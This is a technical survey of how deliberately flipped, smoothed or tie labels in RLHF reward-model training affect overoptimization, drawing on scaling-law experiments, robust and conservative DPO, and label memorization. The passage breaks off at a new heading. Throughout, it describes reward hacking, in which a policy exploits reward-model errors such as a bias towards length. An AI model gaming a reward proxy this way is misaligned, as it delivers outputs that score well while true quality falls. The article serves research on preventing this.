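# Intentional label noise in reward model training: does it reduce or increase exploitability?

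## What is a reward model, how is it exploited, and what noise can be added on purpose?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a language model using people's judgments about text. People, or an AI model standing in for them, compare two responses to the same prompt. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the outcomes of many such comparisons. They then adjust the language model, called the "policy" in this role, so that its responses earn high scores from the reward model.

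A reward model is an estimate from limited data, and some of its scores are wrong. These errors matter because training moves the policy towards responses that score well, including those that score well by mistake. If the reward model overrates long answers, bold type, or a certain opening phrase, the policy drifts towards them. Researchers call this reward hacking. Overoptimization is the measurable version, in which the learned score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

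One family of remedies deliberately alters the preference labels. A developer might reverse some at random, train the model towards 90% confidence instead of certainty, or add pairs marked as ties. Softened labels are an old regularizer in machine learning, but altering labels could easily backfire, since worse data usually makes a worse model. Judging these remedies requires distinguishing three properties of a reward model. Accuracy is how often it scores the preferred response higher. Calibration is how well its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that responses it gives an 80% chance of being preferred are preferred 80% of the time. Robustness, the property that matters here, is how reliable the model remains when a policy optimizes against it, and neither accuracy nor calibration guarantees it.

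### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks the better one. The reward model gives each response a numerical reward, r(x, y) for response y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 assumption about paired comparisons, connects these rewards to the labels. Under this model, the chance that people prefer response A to response B is σ(Δ), where the reward gap Δ is r(x, A) − r(x, B) and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The chance is 50% when the rewards are equal, 75% when the gap is 1.1, and 95% when the gap is 3.

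Training then makes the observed labels as probable as it can. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, give the usual loss for a pair as

−log σ(Δ),

with Δ now the reward of the preferred response less that of the rejected one. A pair that the model gets right by a gap of 2 costs 0.13, and one that it gets wrong by the same gap costs 2.13. Only differences enter the loss, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing.

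The label records which response won but not by how much. After one comparison, a pair on which 99 of 100 people would agree can't be told apart from one that would split them 51 to 49. The slope of the loss, −(1 − σ(Δ)), shrinks as the gap widens but never reaches zero, so on any single pair with a fixed label, training can always lower the loss by widening the gap, which leads to overconfidence. The loss also covers only the responses in the dataset. For an out-of-distribution response, one unlike anything in the training pairs, the score is an extrapolation that was not checked against any label.

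### Two ways of optimizing against the score

The simpler method is best-of-n: sample n responses from the policy and keep the one with the highest reward. It leaves the policy's weights alone. The usual measure of how hard it pushes is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of chosen responses has moved from the distribution the policy started with. For best-of-n a formula gives it:

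KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Sixteen samples give a KL of 1.8 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural), a thousand give 5.9, and 60,000 give about 10. Each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, stopped at 12,500 samples per prompt, or 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many samples for each of 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 GPU hours.

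Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, in small steps that make high-scoring responses more likely. The usual algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained language models on a reward with a penalty for straying:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β_KL · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the policy under training, π₀ is its starting point and β_KL sets the strength of the penalty. On average the second term equals β_KL times the KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues wanted it for several reasons, and one bears directly on exploitation: it keeps the policy near the range of responses where r is valid.

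### The gold-and-proxy experiment

Detecting overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of a great many responses, and human judgments at that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead of people. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth, the "gold" reward, and used that model to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimized policies against the proxies and plotted the gold reward against KL. Most of the evidence on label noise and exploitation comes from this design or a variant of it.

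Their labels contained no noise, because the response with the higher gold score always won, however small the margin. The team had tried drawing labels at random instead and saw noisier results.

Gold reward rose at first and later fell. Writing d for √KL, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves described it:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

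Here α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the penalty weight above), and the starting policy has a gold reward of zero. Roughly, α is how fast gold reward rises at first, and β is how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β), so halving β doubles the best attainable gold reward and quadruples the KL at which it occurs. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. They trust the reinforcement learning form less near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

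The second curve also fits fairly well in another setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d fit about as well as the curve, so the evidence for the exact shape is weaker than the evidence for the rise and fall.

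Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants using Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure goes bad once people aim at it. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Then each extra point of proxy reward brings on average Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) points of gold reward. Some of the optimization only selects for favorable noise, but the gold reward never falls. The measured curves do fall, so this noise can't be the full explanation. Gao and colleagues suggest that the proxy also fails out of distribution. For example, a proxy that has learned from ordinary pairs that longer responses are better will keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They attribute β mostly to failures of this kind, and the shortfall in α to the simple noise.

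### More data, less overoptimization

With the proxy fixed at 12 million parameters, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance, and larger models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to improve on that. Four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not change the gold score, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

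Gao and colleagues also suspected that any two proxy reward models with the same validation loss would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their model size and training data, but they found only weak evidence for this. If it were true in general, a noisy training set would do harm only to the extent that it raised the loss on clean held-out pairs.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on data. In their simplified model, a policy with a KL budget of K, informed by M comparisons, cannot gain more than

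σ_R √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ_R is the spread of gold rewards and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), the data have no more to give and further pressure only risks overoptimization. Ten times as many comparisons buy about 2.3 more nats, which is not much. They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, peak gold reward followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.992. Plain log M did nearly as well, at 0.990, and a straight line in M did badly, at 0.571.

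They also repeated the experiment with labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which made 33.6% of them differ from the noise-free ones. The pattern held, with a somewhat looser fit. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons for the noise to average out.

### What counts as exploitability

Three quantities from these plots make the word "exploitable" precise:

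- the peak gold reward, which is the most that anyone can get out of the reward model;
- the KL at that peak, which is how hard one can push before things get worse;
- the gap between proxy and gold reward at a given KL, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign of how far the policy has exploited the proxy.

A reward model is less exploitable if the gold reward peaks higher and at a larger KL distance, and if the gap between proxy and gold reward is smaller. These measures can rank reward models differently. KL distances are not comparable across optimization methods. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization or overoptimization. The gap is meaningful only if the two rewards share a scale, and shrinking every proxy score narrows it without changing which response scores highest. The peak gold reward is the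 hardest of the three to distort, but it doesn't measure what happens when a developer optimizes past the peak, and with real human preferences there is no gold curve to show where to stop.

### The interventions

| Intervention | What the developer changes | What its advocates hope for |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Swap the preferred and the rejected response in a random share ε of pairs | Smaller reward gaps and less extreme scores for a policy to chase |
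| Label smoothing | Train towards a target of 1 − ε for the preferred response, and leave every label as it is | Less overconfidence and better generalization to new responses |
| Tie labels on augmented pairs | Add pairs made of responses to other prompts, with a target of 0.5 | A reward model that ignores length, formatting and stock phrases |
| Ensembles | Train several reward models and combine their scores by the mean, the minimum, or the mean less a penalty for disagreement | Errors that one model makes and the others do not share stop paying off |

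Labels can be flipped in two slightly different ways. Shen and colleagues swap each pair independently with probability ε. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) instead swaps a fixed share of the pairs in the dataset. The difference hardly matters on a large dataset. In that paper, as in the work of Coste and colleagues, the flips imitate bad annotation so that the researchers can test some other remedy against it. Far fewer researchers advocate flipping as a defence in its own right than its place at the top of the table suggests.

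Some papers favour label smoothing, which uses the loss −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ), where the second term penalizes a very wide gap. *RRPO* (2025), a method for training emotional speech synthesis, includes smoothing among its defences against reward hacking, arguing that hard labels make the reward model overconfident about ambiguous emotions. *GRAM* (2025), which builds general-purpose reward models, uses smoothing to improve generalization and calls it critical there, though it acknowledges that smoothing has not helped language models much in the past. The meaning of ε varies between papers. *RRPO* spreads ε over all classes, including the correct one, so with two classes its target for the right answer would be 1 − ε/2 rather than 1 − ε.

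The tie labels come from *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). If the longer response wins in 80% of preference pairs, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting words. The ordinary training set doesn't reveal this, because both responses always address the prompt. *RRM* therefore shuffles the dataset to create pairs that include responses to other prompts. If only one response belongs to the prompt, it wins. If neither does, the label is a tie, regardless of length or formatting, and the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal (Δ = 0). Whether this counts as noise is debatable, since two irrelevant answers arguably deserve equal scores. It belongs in the comparison because, like smoothing, it replaces certainty with a softer target, though only on chosen pairs.

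Ensembles don't change the labels, but researchers often combine them with noisy labels. Coste and colleagues train five reward models on identical data with different random seeds, which changes the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. They point out that using the mean of the five scores is not cautious, because one member that greatly overrates a response can still make the mean too high. Using the minimum fails only when every member overrates the response, though it may underrate good responses. A third rule subtracts the variance between members, multiplied by a factor that researchers have to choose, from the mean.

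### Annotator error is a different kind of noise

Preference data are noisy even before anyone adds noise on purpose. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers agreed with each other on 72% of pairs, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced its training data and 77.3% in a separate group. Two other papers report lower agreement. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. *Safe RLHF* (2023) found 61.65% when crowdworkers gave one overall verdict and 69.00% when they judged only helpfulness.

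Shen and colleagues quote 76% and 73% from earlier work, and Coste and colleagues give 60–75% as the typical range. The low end of that range is based partly on the 60% reported by Ziegler and colleagues, which isn't comparable with figures for pairs because their task was to pick the best of four responses, where guessing yields 25%.

Agreement between annotators also differs from the share of correct labels. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each annotator misses it independently at a rate e. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is (1 − e)² + e². An agreement of 75% then corresponds to an error rate of about 15%, not 25%. Coste and colleagues flip 25% of labels to match a disagreement of about 25%, which is too many under these assumptions. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a pool of 13 simulated annotators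 and also flipped 25% of their labels. A single annotation departed from the majority at a rate of 0.43 in the simulation and 0.35 among people, so this simulation was also too noisy.

Human error is uneven as well. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days. They chose the same side 34 out of 46 times when they had first called one response "much better", but only 17 out of 29 times, close to chance, when they had called it "slightly better". The samples are small, but the pattern fits the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts more mistakes on close pairs, where a wrong label does little harm. Random flips affect obvious pairs just as often. Some human error is also systematic: Dubois and colleagues found that their annotators preferred longer outputs, a bias that more labels from the same people would not average away.

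Nobody knows the true error rate of a given dataset. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that an automatic label checker flagged 38.97% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data, but only 3.58% in HelpSteer, another human-labelled dataset. The flagged pairs are suspected errors, not confirmed ones. Still, a developer who flips a further 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF is adding noise to data that is already noisy.

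### Noise in the reward is different again

Other studies corrupt the reward while the policy trains, usually on tasks where a program can check the answer, so no learned reward model is needed. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python and randomly flips the unit-test results. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results consistent with an earlier prediction that such noise can mainly affect the speed of learning, as long as the reward stays informative. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) report less reassuring results in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, where they corrupted the answers for up to 90% of training prompts. Qwen models tolerated the noise on mathematics and science, where their earlier training was strong, but Llama models failed to generalize even under moderate noise.

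These findings do not carry over directly to reward models. When each verdict is flipped independently, the policy has no consistent error to learn. But a reward model trained on flipped labels stops changing once its training ends, so any errors the flips caused in its scores remain, and the policy can exploit the same error thousands of times.

### Two opposed intuitions

The argument for adding noise deliberately is that it reduces overconfidence. Training on clean labels keeps widening the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, so the reward model ends up giving extreme scores that its data cannot justify, and optimizing a policy steers it towards those scores. Contradictory or softened labels remove the pressure to widen the gap. Shen and colleagues found that as they flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved closer to 0.5, on every dataset and at every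 model size they tried. They did not optimize a policy against the resulting models, so they did not test whether milder scores are safer.

The case against adding label noise is that the reward model can learn the errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that reward models memorize the wrong patterns in noisy labels and that policies then exploit them. Even uncommon errors can do damage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that a reward model can be accurate on average while optimization concentrates on the region where it greatly overestimates the reward.

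Dubois and colleagues found some evidence that label noise contributes to overoptimization. Policies overoptimized when the labels came from people or from a noisy simulated pool, but not when they came from a single, consistent GPT-4 prompt. The pool combined 13 differing annotators with random label flips, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the flips. When the researchers varied the two separately, overoptimization was strongest with both and seemed to occur with flips alone. But noise cannot be the whole cause, because policies in Gao and colleagues' experiments overoptimized even with perfectly consistent labels.

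The two intuitions are partly compatible, because overconfidence depends on how large the reward gaps are, while exploitable error depends on which responses score highest. A developer can shrink every gap in a reward model and still leave the wrong response with the top score.

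## What do flipped or softened labels do to the reward that is learned?

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, given enough comparisons with clean labels, a Bradley–Terry reward converges to the true reward up to an additive constant, so the gap it learns between two responses equals the true gap. Flipping or smoothing the labels changes the reward the model converges to, and more data does not correct this.

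### Flips and smoothing have the same expected loss

Take two responses, A and B, with a true reward gap Δ, so that people prefer A with probability p = σ(Δ). If a developer flips each label with probability ε, the chance that the final label favors A becomes

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Write g for the gap that the reward model learns. Its average loss on the flipped labels is

−q log σ(g) − (1 − q) log σ(−g).

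Label smoothing softens the training targets instead of flipping labels. A label for A then has loss −(1 − ε) log σ(g) − ε log σ(−g), and a label for B has the same loss with g and −g swapped. A label for A occurs with probability p and one for B with probability 1 − p, so the total weight on −log σ(g) is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which is again q. Smoothing therefore has the same expected loss as flipping, as does replacing a random share 2ε of the labels with ties. Smoothing and flipping differ only in that actual flips vary randomly around this average, which adds variance when data are limited.

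The slope of the loss with respect to g is σ(g) − q. Setting it to zero gives the learned gap:

g = logit(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)), where logit(q) = log[q/(1 − q)].

Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, derive the same result in terms of probabilities and let ε depend on the model's prediction.

### Order survives on each pair, but distance does not

As long as ε is below one half, q is above one half exactly when p is, so the better response keeps the higher score. The size of the gap changes a good deal:

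| True gap | Learned gap, ε = 0.05 | Learned gap, ε = 0.1 | Learned gap, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 2.05 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 2.94 | 2.19 | 1.10 |
| No limit | 2.94 | 2.20 | 1.10 |

The last row is the cap on the learned gap, log((1 − ε)/ε). However much better A is, at least a share ε of the labels favors B, so a reward model that fits those labels can't give A more than a 1 − ε probability of being preferred. Small gaps shrink by a factor of about 1 − 2ε and wide ones by much more. At a flip rate of 25%, a gap of 1 shrinks by about half and a gap of 4 by about three quarters. True gaps of 4 and 8 end up only 0.05 apart, because the learned gap is already close to the cap at 4.

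Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, flip labels on purpose to hide what each annotator chose. They prove that the log-odds shrink to at most a fraction 1 − ε of their clean value (the formula above gives the tighter 1 − 2ε). A privacy budget of b sets the flip rate at 1/(1 + e^b), and substituting that rate into the cap gives exactly b. The privacy budget therefore limits both what a label can reveal about an annotator and how wide a reward gap the labels can teach.

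A reward that ranks responses correctly but gets the gaps between their scores wrong doesn't hurt best-of-n, which only looks at which response scores highest. For reinforcement learning, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that a correct ranking is enough for the optimal KL-penalized policy to improve on the starting policy. The optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows with the response's score, so probability moves from worse responses to better ones. The theorem doesn't establish how large the improvement is, or whether smaller gaps also make a policy safer.

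Nishimori and colleagues use this result to argue for symmetric losses, where ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) is a constant K. Under random flips at rate ε, the expected loss on a correctly labelled pair is (1 − ε)ℓ(g) + εℓ(−g) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(g) + εK, so the flips rescale the loss without moving its minimizer. Flips do move the minimum of the logistic loss used in ordinary reward modeling, because it is not symmetric. But symmetric losses can lose all information about how far apart two rewards should be. With the sigmoid loss, σ(−g), the best gap on a single pair is infinite whenever one response is even slightly more likely to win.

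The flip rate can differ depending on whether the first or second response in a pair won. Suppose the first-listed response wins 80% of the time, and someone flips half the labels on the other 20% and none of the rest. Nishimori and colleagues show that this has the same expected loss as a uniform flip rate of 10%, because swapping two responses only changes the sign of their reward gap. Their example of one-sided noise is an annotator who always favors GPT-4, but this doesn't seem to fit, because that annotator's errors depend on the content of the responses and a reward model can learn to recognize GPT-4's style.

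### One score per response cannot meet every target

The formula sets a target score gap for each pair of responses separately. But a reward model gives each response a single score, so the gap between responses A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

If ε = 0.1 and response A is two points better than B, which is two points better than C, the labels shrink each two-point gap to 1.42. Those gaps add up to 2.83 between A and C, but the labels comparing A and C directly, whose true gap is 4, imply a gap of 2.05. No three scores can match all three gaps. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the loss is lowest when the two smaller gaps are about 1.2 each and the gap between A and C is about 2.4. None of these matches the gap its labels imply, and the gap between A and C exceeds the cap of 2.20.

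The cap therefore limits the score gap that best fits the labels on any one pair, but not the overall spread of the scores. If eleven responses are each two points better than the one before, and annotators compare only neighbors, the learned scores at the same flip rate span about 14 points, more than six times the cap. A policy can still find very high scores under a reward model trained this way.

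The conflict can even reverse the order of two responses. Suppose the true rewards are 4 for A, 3 for B, 2 for M and 0 for C, and annotators compare A with C, B with M, and M with C. The learned score of A is 2.05 above C. B scores 0.78 above M, and M scores 1.42 above C, which puts B 2.19 above C. B therefore outranks A, although people would prefer A to B 73% of the time. With clean labels, the same three comparisons would have ranked all four responses correctly.

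This can't happen if annotators compare every pair of responses equally often. At the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted number of wins matches its observed number, and a better response still wins more often after flipping. Real preference data cover far fewer pairs, and a reward model scores most responses by what they share with others. Flips can cause this problem through those indirect comparisons. The order-preservation theorem also assumes that every pair of responses has some chance of appearing in the data.

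Not all noise has this effect. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, compare random flips with "uncertain" labels, which favor the better response with probability σ(Δ/ω) for some constant ω. Uncertain labels shrink the learned gap to Δ/ω but don't cap it, and the gaps still add up. At ω = 2, for example, gaps of 2, 2 and 4 become 1, 1 and 2. The cap and the conflict come from flips on obvious pairs, whereas this kind of noise mostly flips labels on close pairs.

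### If the labels are deterministic, smoothing erases the margin

The labels discussed so far carry information about how far apart two responses are, because near ties split almost evenly and clear wins don't. Gao and colleagues' noise-free gold labels carry no such information, because p is 1 on every pair. Clean training on them has no finite optimum, since scaling up any correctly ordered set of scores lowers the loss. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) relies on this scaling to fit a probabilistic preference model to noiseless preferences.

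When labels are deterministic, smoothing gives the reward gap between two responses a finite target, but the target is the same for every pair. At ε = 0.1, the loss for a pair is lowest at a gap of 2.20, whether the better response is slightly better or much better. Three ranked responses can't all be 2.20 apart, because the gap between the best and the worst is the sum of the other two, and the best compromise puts neighbors about 1.6 apart. The reward model therefore learns something close to a ranking, in which a trivial improvement raises the score as much as a large one.

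Human data lie in between. People disagree on close pairs, but Huang and colleagues point out that each prompt appears only once or a few times in the dataset. The labels are therefore effectively deterministic for a model that memorizes individual pairs, while a model that pools similar pairs can recover how often people disagree.

Huang and colleagues propose smoothing uncertain pairs more than certain ones. Without smoothing, the gradient on a pair is right on average but varies with the sampled label. When the smoothing rate ε is 0.5, the gradient doesn't vary, but it is wrong unless the pair is a toss-up. The gradient's squared error is lowest at ε = 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better response wins. This is zero for a certain win and one half for a toss-up. Because p is unknown, their algorithm estimates how often labels contradict the model's predictions at each level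 of confidence and smooths by that amount. In the limit, the learned probability for the better response is 1 − 2p + 2p². A true reward gap of 1 becomes 0.43 and a gap of 4 becomes 3.31, so small gaps shrink the most proportionally and the learned gap has no cap. Constant smoothing shrinks large gaps the most proportionally and does cap the learned gap.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and studied the tenth of the pairs with the widest average reward gap, where the labels are closest to certain. With hard labels, the training loss on these pairs quickly fell to zero, and they concluded that the model was learning surface patterns. With softened labels, the loss cannot reach zero (at ε = 0.1 it can't go below 0.33), and the model did much better. They attribute the improvement to more robust features,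 though the loss curves alone don't establish that. They also tried an adaptive margin, which trains the model toward a wider gap on pairs where the ten models had found a wider one. This has the opposite effect to smoothing, and by itself it helped only slightly on these pairs, whose gaps were already large.

### Putting the noise into the likelihood instead

A developer can also use a flip rate to change what the reward model predicts instead of changing the target. In code, this is easy to confuse with smoothing.

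Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned rewards for Atari games and simulated robots from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random. Half of those random answers come out right anyway, so the assumption amounts to a flip rate of 5%. Their reason was that people make mistakes at a constant rate, one that does not fall to zero however large the difference in reward. The loss for a pair is then

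−log[ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(g)], with ε = 0.05,

where g is now the gap in favor of the response that the person chose.

If labels flip at rate ε, this loss is lowest when ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(g) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ), which means g = Δ. The reward model recovers the true gap because the likelihood already accounts for the flipped labels.

If the labels are in fact clean, the noise-aware loss stretches the reward gaps, which is the exact inverse of smoothing. At ε = 0.05, smoothing compresses every gap to below 2.94, whereas the noise-aware loss turns a true gap of 2 into 2.49 and sends every gap above 2.94 to infinity. A developer who used Christiano and colleagues' assumption to curb overconfidence would increase it instead. The scale mattered less in Christiano and colleagues' own system because they normalized the predicted rewards to a constant standard deviation before training the policy.

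The noise-aware loss also gives less weight to labels that strongly disagree with the model. Suppose that ε is 0.1 and the model favors one response by 4 points, but the label favors the other. Under the ordinary loss, the gradient on the score gap has a magnitude of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. Under the noise-aware loss, the magnitude is 0.12, and it falls towards zero as the disagreement grows. In effect, the training target becomes the probability that the label is correct, given the model's current scores. *RE-PO*, a more recent alignment method, explicitly infers this probability for each label using expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating hidden facts and refitting the model.

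The drawback is that the model's own predictions determine which labels are treated as errors. If the model is confidently wrong about a response, training will discount the accurate labels that should correct it. This difficulty also appears in the mathematics of Chowdhury and colleagues' work on privacy, where they needed the noise-aware loss to be strongly convex (curving upwards everywhere, with a single minimum). They could guarantee this only when the flip rate was low enough for the cap to exceed the widest gap their model could express. For gaps of up to 4, the flip rate must be below 1.8%.

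### Conservative and robust DPO

The same choice appears in direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model. DPO uses the policy's own log-probabilities to define an implicit reward for each response, β_KL · log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)], and applies the usual logistic loss to the gap between two such rewards. The loss is L(g) = −log σ(g), where g is the gap in favor of the labelled winner.

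Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell described in a 2023 note, is label smoothing:

(1 − ε)L(g) + εL(−g).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose a loss with a minus sign and a rescaling:

[(1 − ε)L(g) − εL(−g)] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose a pair's correct label gives a gap of g and is flipped with probability ε. In the expected loss, L(g) has the coefficient [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which is 1, and L(−g) has the coefficient [ε(1 − ε) − ε(1 − ε)]/(1 − 2ε), which is 0. The minus sign therefore cancels the effect of the flips on average, leaving the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels.

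Robust DPO thus corrects for noise it assumes is already in the labels, while conservative DPO adds more. People often recommend the conservative loss for noisy labels, and it can be derived as an upper bound on the noise-aware loss of the previous subsection, but the two losses have different minima. If 10% of the labels are already wrong, smoothing at 0.1 leaves the policy with the gaps it would have learned without smoothing if 18% of the labels were wrong.

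The targets make the contrast plain. At ε = 0.1, conservative DPO trains towards a probability of 0.9 for the labelled winner, and robust DPO trains towards 1.125. No probability can reach 1.125, so on any single pair the robust loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and only contradictory labels on similar pairs hold it back. The pull that one label exerts on the gap, again at ε = 0.1, depends on the loss as follows:

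| Loss | Model agrees with the label by 4 | Model is undecided | Model disagrees by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Smoothed (conservative) | −0.08 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Noise-aware likelihood | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Unbiased (robust) | 0.14 | 0.63 | 1.11 |

A positive number moves the gap towards the labelled winner. Only smoothing can pull back a gap that already agrees with its label. The two losses that assume noise have the same optimum with unlimited data, but they treat suspicious labels differently. The noise-aware likelihood mostly ignores such a label, while the unbiased loss moves the gap towards it more strongly than ordinary training does and relies on other labels to undo the mistake, which requires more data. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO on clean labels, or four times as many at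 a flip rate of 25%.

One experiment tested the losses on a task where GPT-2 Large completes film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplies the true reward, which is higher for more positive reviews. The training set held 10,000 pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, DPO scored 0.99 on clean labels and 0.88 on flipped ones. On the flipped labels, conservative DPO scored 0.83, worse than ordinary DPO, and robust DPO scored 0.99. When policies were instead optimized with PPO against separately trained reward models, the ordinary loss reached 0.78, smoothing 0.87 and the unbiased loss 0.94.

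Smoothing therefore hurt in one pipeline and helped in the other, possibly because the two respond differently to the cap on the reward gap. Smoothing at 0.4 on top of 40% flips is like flipping 48% of the labels, which caps the gap at 0.08. In DPO the gap is the policy's own shift in log-probability, so a policy that fits this target barely changes, whereas PPO can keep increasing a reward even when its gaps are tiny. The evidence is thin, because individual reviews varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.23 to 0.41 in the three noisy PPO runs, and each of those runs gives a single end point rather than a curve of gold reward against KL.

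Chowdhury and colleagues ran a second test on Anthropic's dialogue data without adding flips, so the only errors were those already in the labels. They measured how much each method raised the policy's win rate against the responses that annotators had chosen. With Llama-2-7B and GPT-4 as the judge, the improvement over the starting policy was 45.78% for DPO, 39.16% for conservative DPO and 51.20% for robust DPO. The order was the same with GPT-2 Large. This order is expected if the labels contain real errors, because robust DPO corrects for noise while conservative DPO adds more. The comparison somewhat favors robust DPO, because they chose ε = 0.1 as the best setting for that method and then used it for conservative DPO as well.

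## Does it matter whether labels are flipped once or afresh at every step?

A developer can reverse 10% of the labels once before training, or give every label a new 10% chance of reversal each time its pair comes up. Both procedures have the same expected loss as label smoothing. They differ only when training makes several passes over the data, because in a single pass each label gets one random draw either way.

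Over three passes at a flip rate of 10%, fixed flips show the model the reversed label every time on 10% of pairs. Fresh flips do that on only 0.1% of pairs. They reverse the label twice on another 2.7% and once on 24.3%, so the model usually sees the original label more often than the reversed one. With more passes, the average label under fresh flips approaches 1 − ε on every pair, which is the target that smoothing uses from the start.

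It matters because flipping labels caps the reward gap the model learns between two responses, and that cap can fail if the flips are fixed. A reward model that can memorize individual pairs can fit a fixed wrong label and keep widening the gap in the wrong direction. With fresh flips at every step, each pair eventually appears with both labels, so the cap holds even if the model memorizes pairs.

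### When do networks memorize fixed errors?

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, prove that a small image network trained with flipped labels learns in two stages. Each input has one patch that reveals its class and one patch of random background. The network first learns the class pattern, fits the correctly labelled examples and classifies the flipped ones by their true class. Later, as the training loss approaches zero, it uses the backgrounds to memorize many of the wrong labels. Its test error is then at least half the flip rate, partly because the test inputs reuse backgrounds from training. Stopping training after the first stage avoids this error.

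Language models often follow the same pattern. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), models trained on sums with some corrupted answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143, first gave the correct answer even to the corrupted sums, with accuracy near 100% by step 4,000. They memorized the wrong answers only later. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) found that BERT, an early language model, ignored noisy labels for a long phase of fine-tuning, whereas a pretrained image network began memorizing them at once.

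Networks don't always fit clean labels first. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that small networks learning modular arithmetic fitted the noisy labels first when every training step used the full dataset. The order also depends on the kind of error. In *NoiseBench* (2024), models trained to pick out names in text fitted the clean labels first when the annotation errors were simulated, but fitted real errors from the beginning. Deliberate flips resemble simulated errors, so early stopping probably protects against them better than against annotators' existing mistakes.

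### What do reward models memorize?

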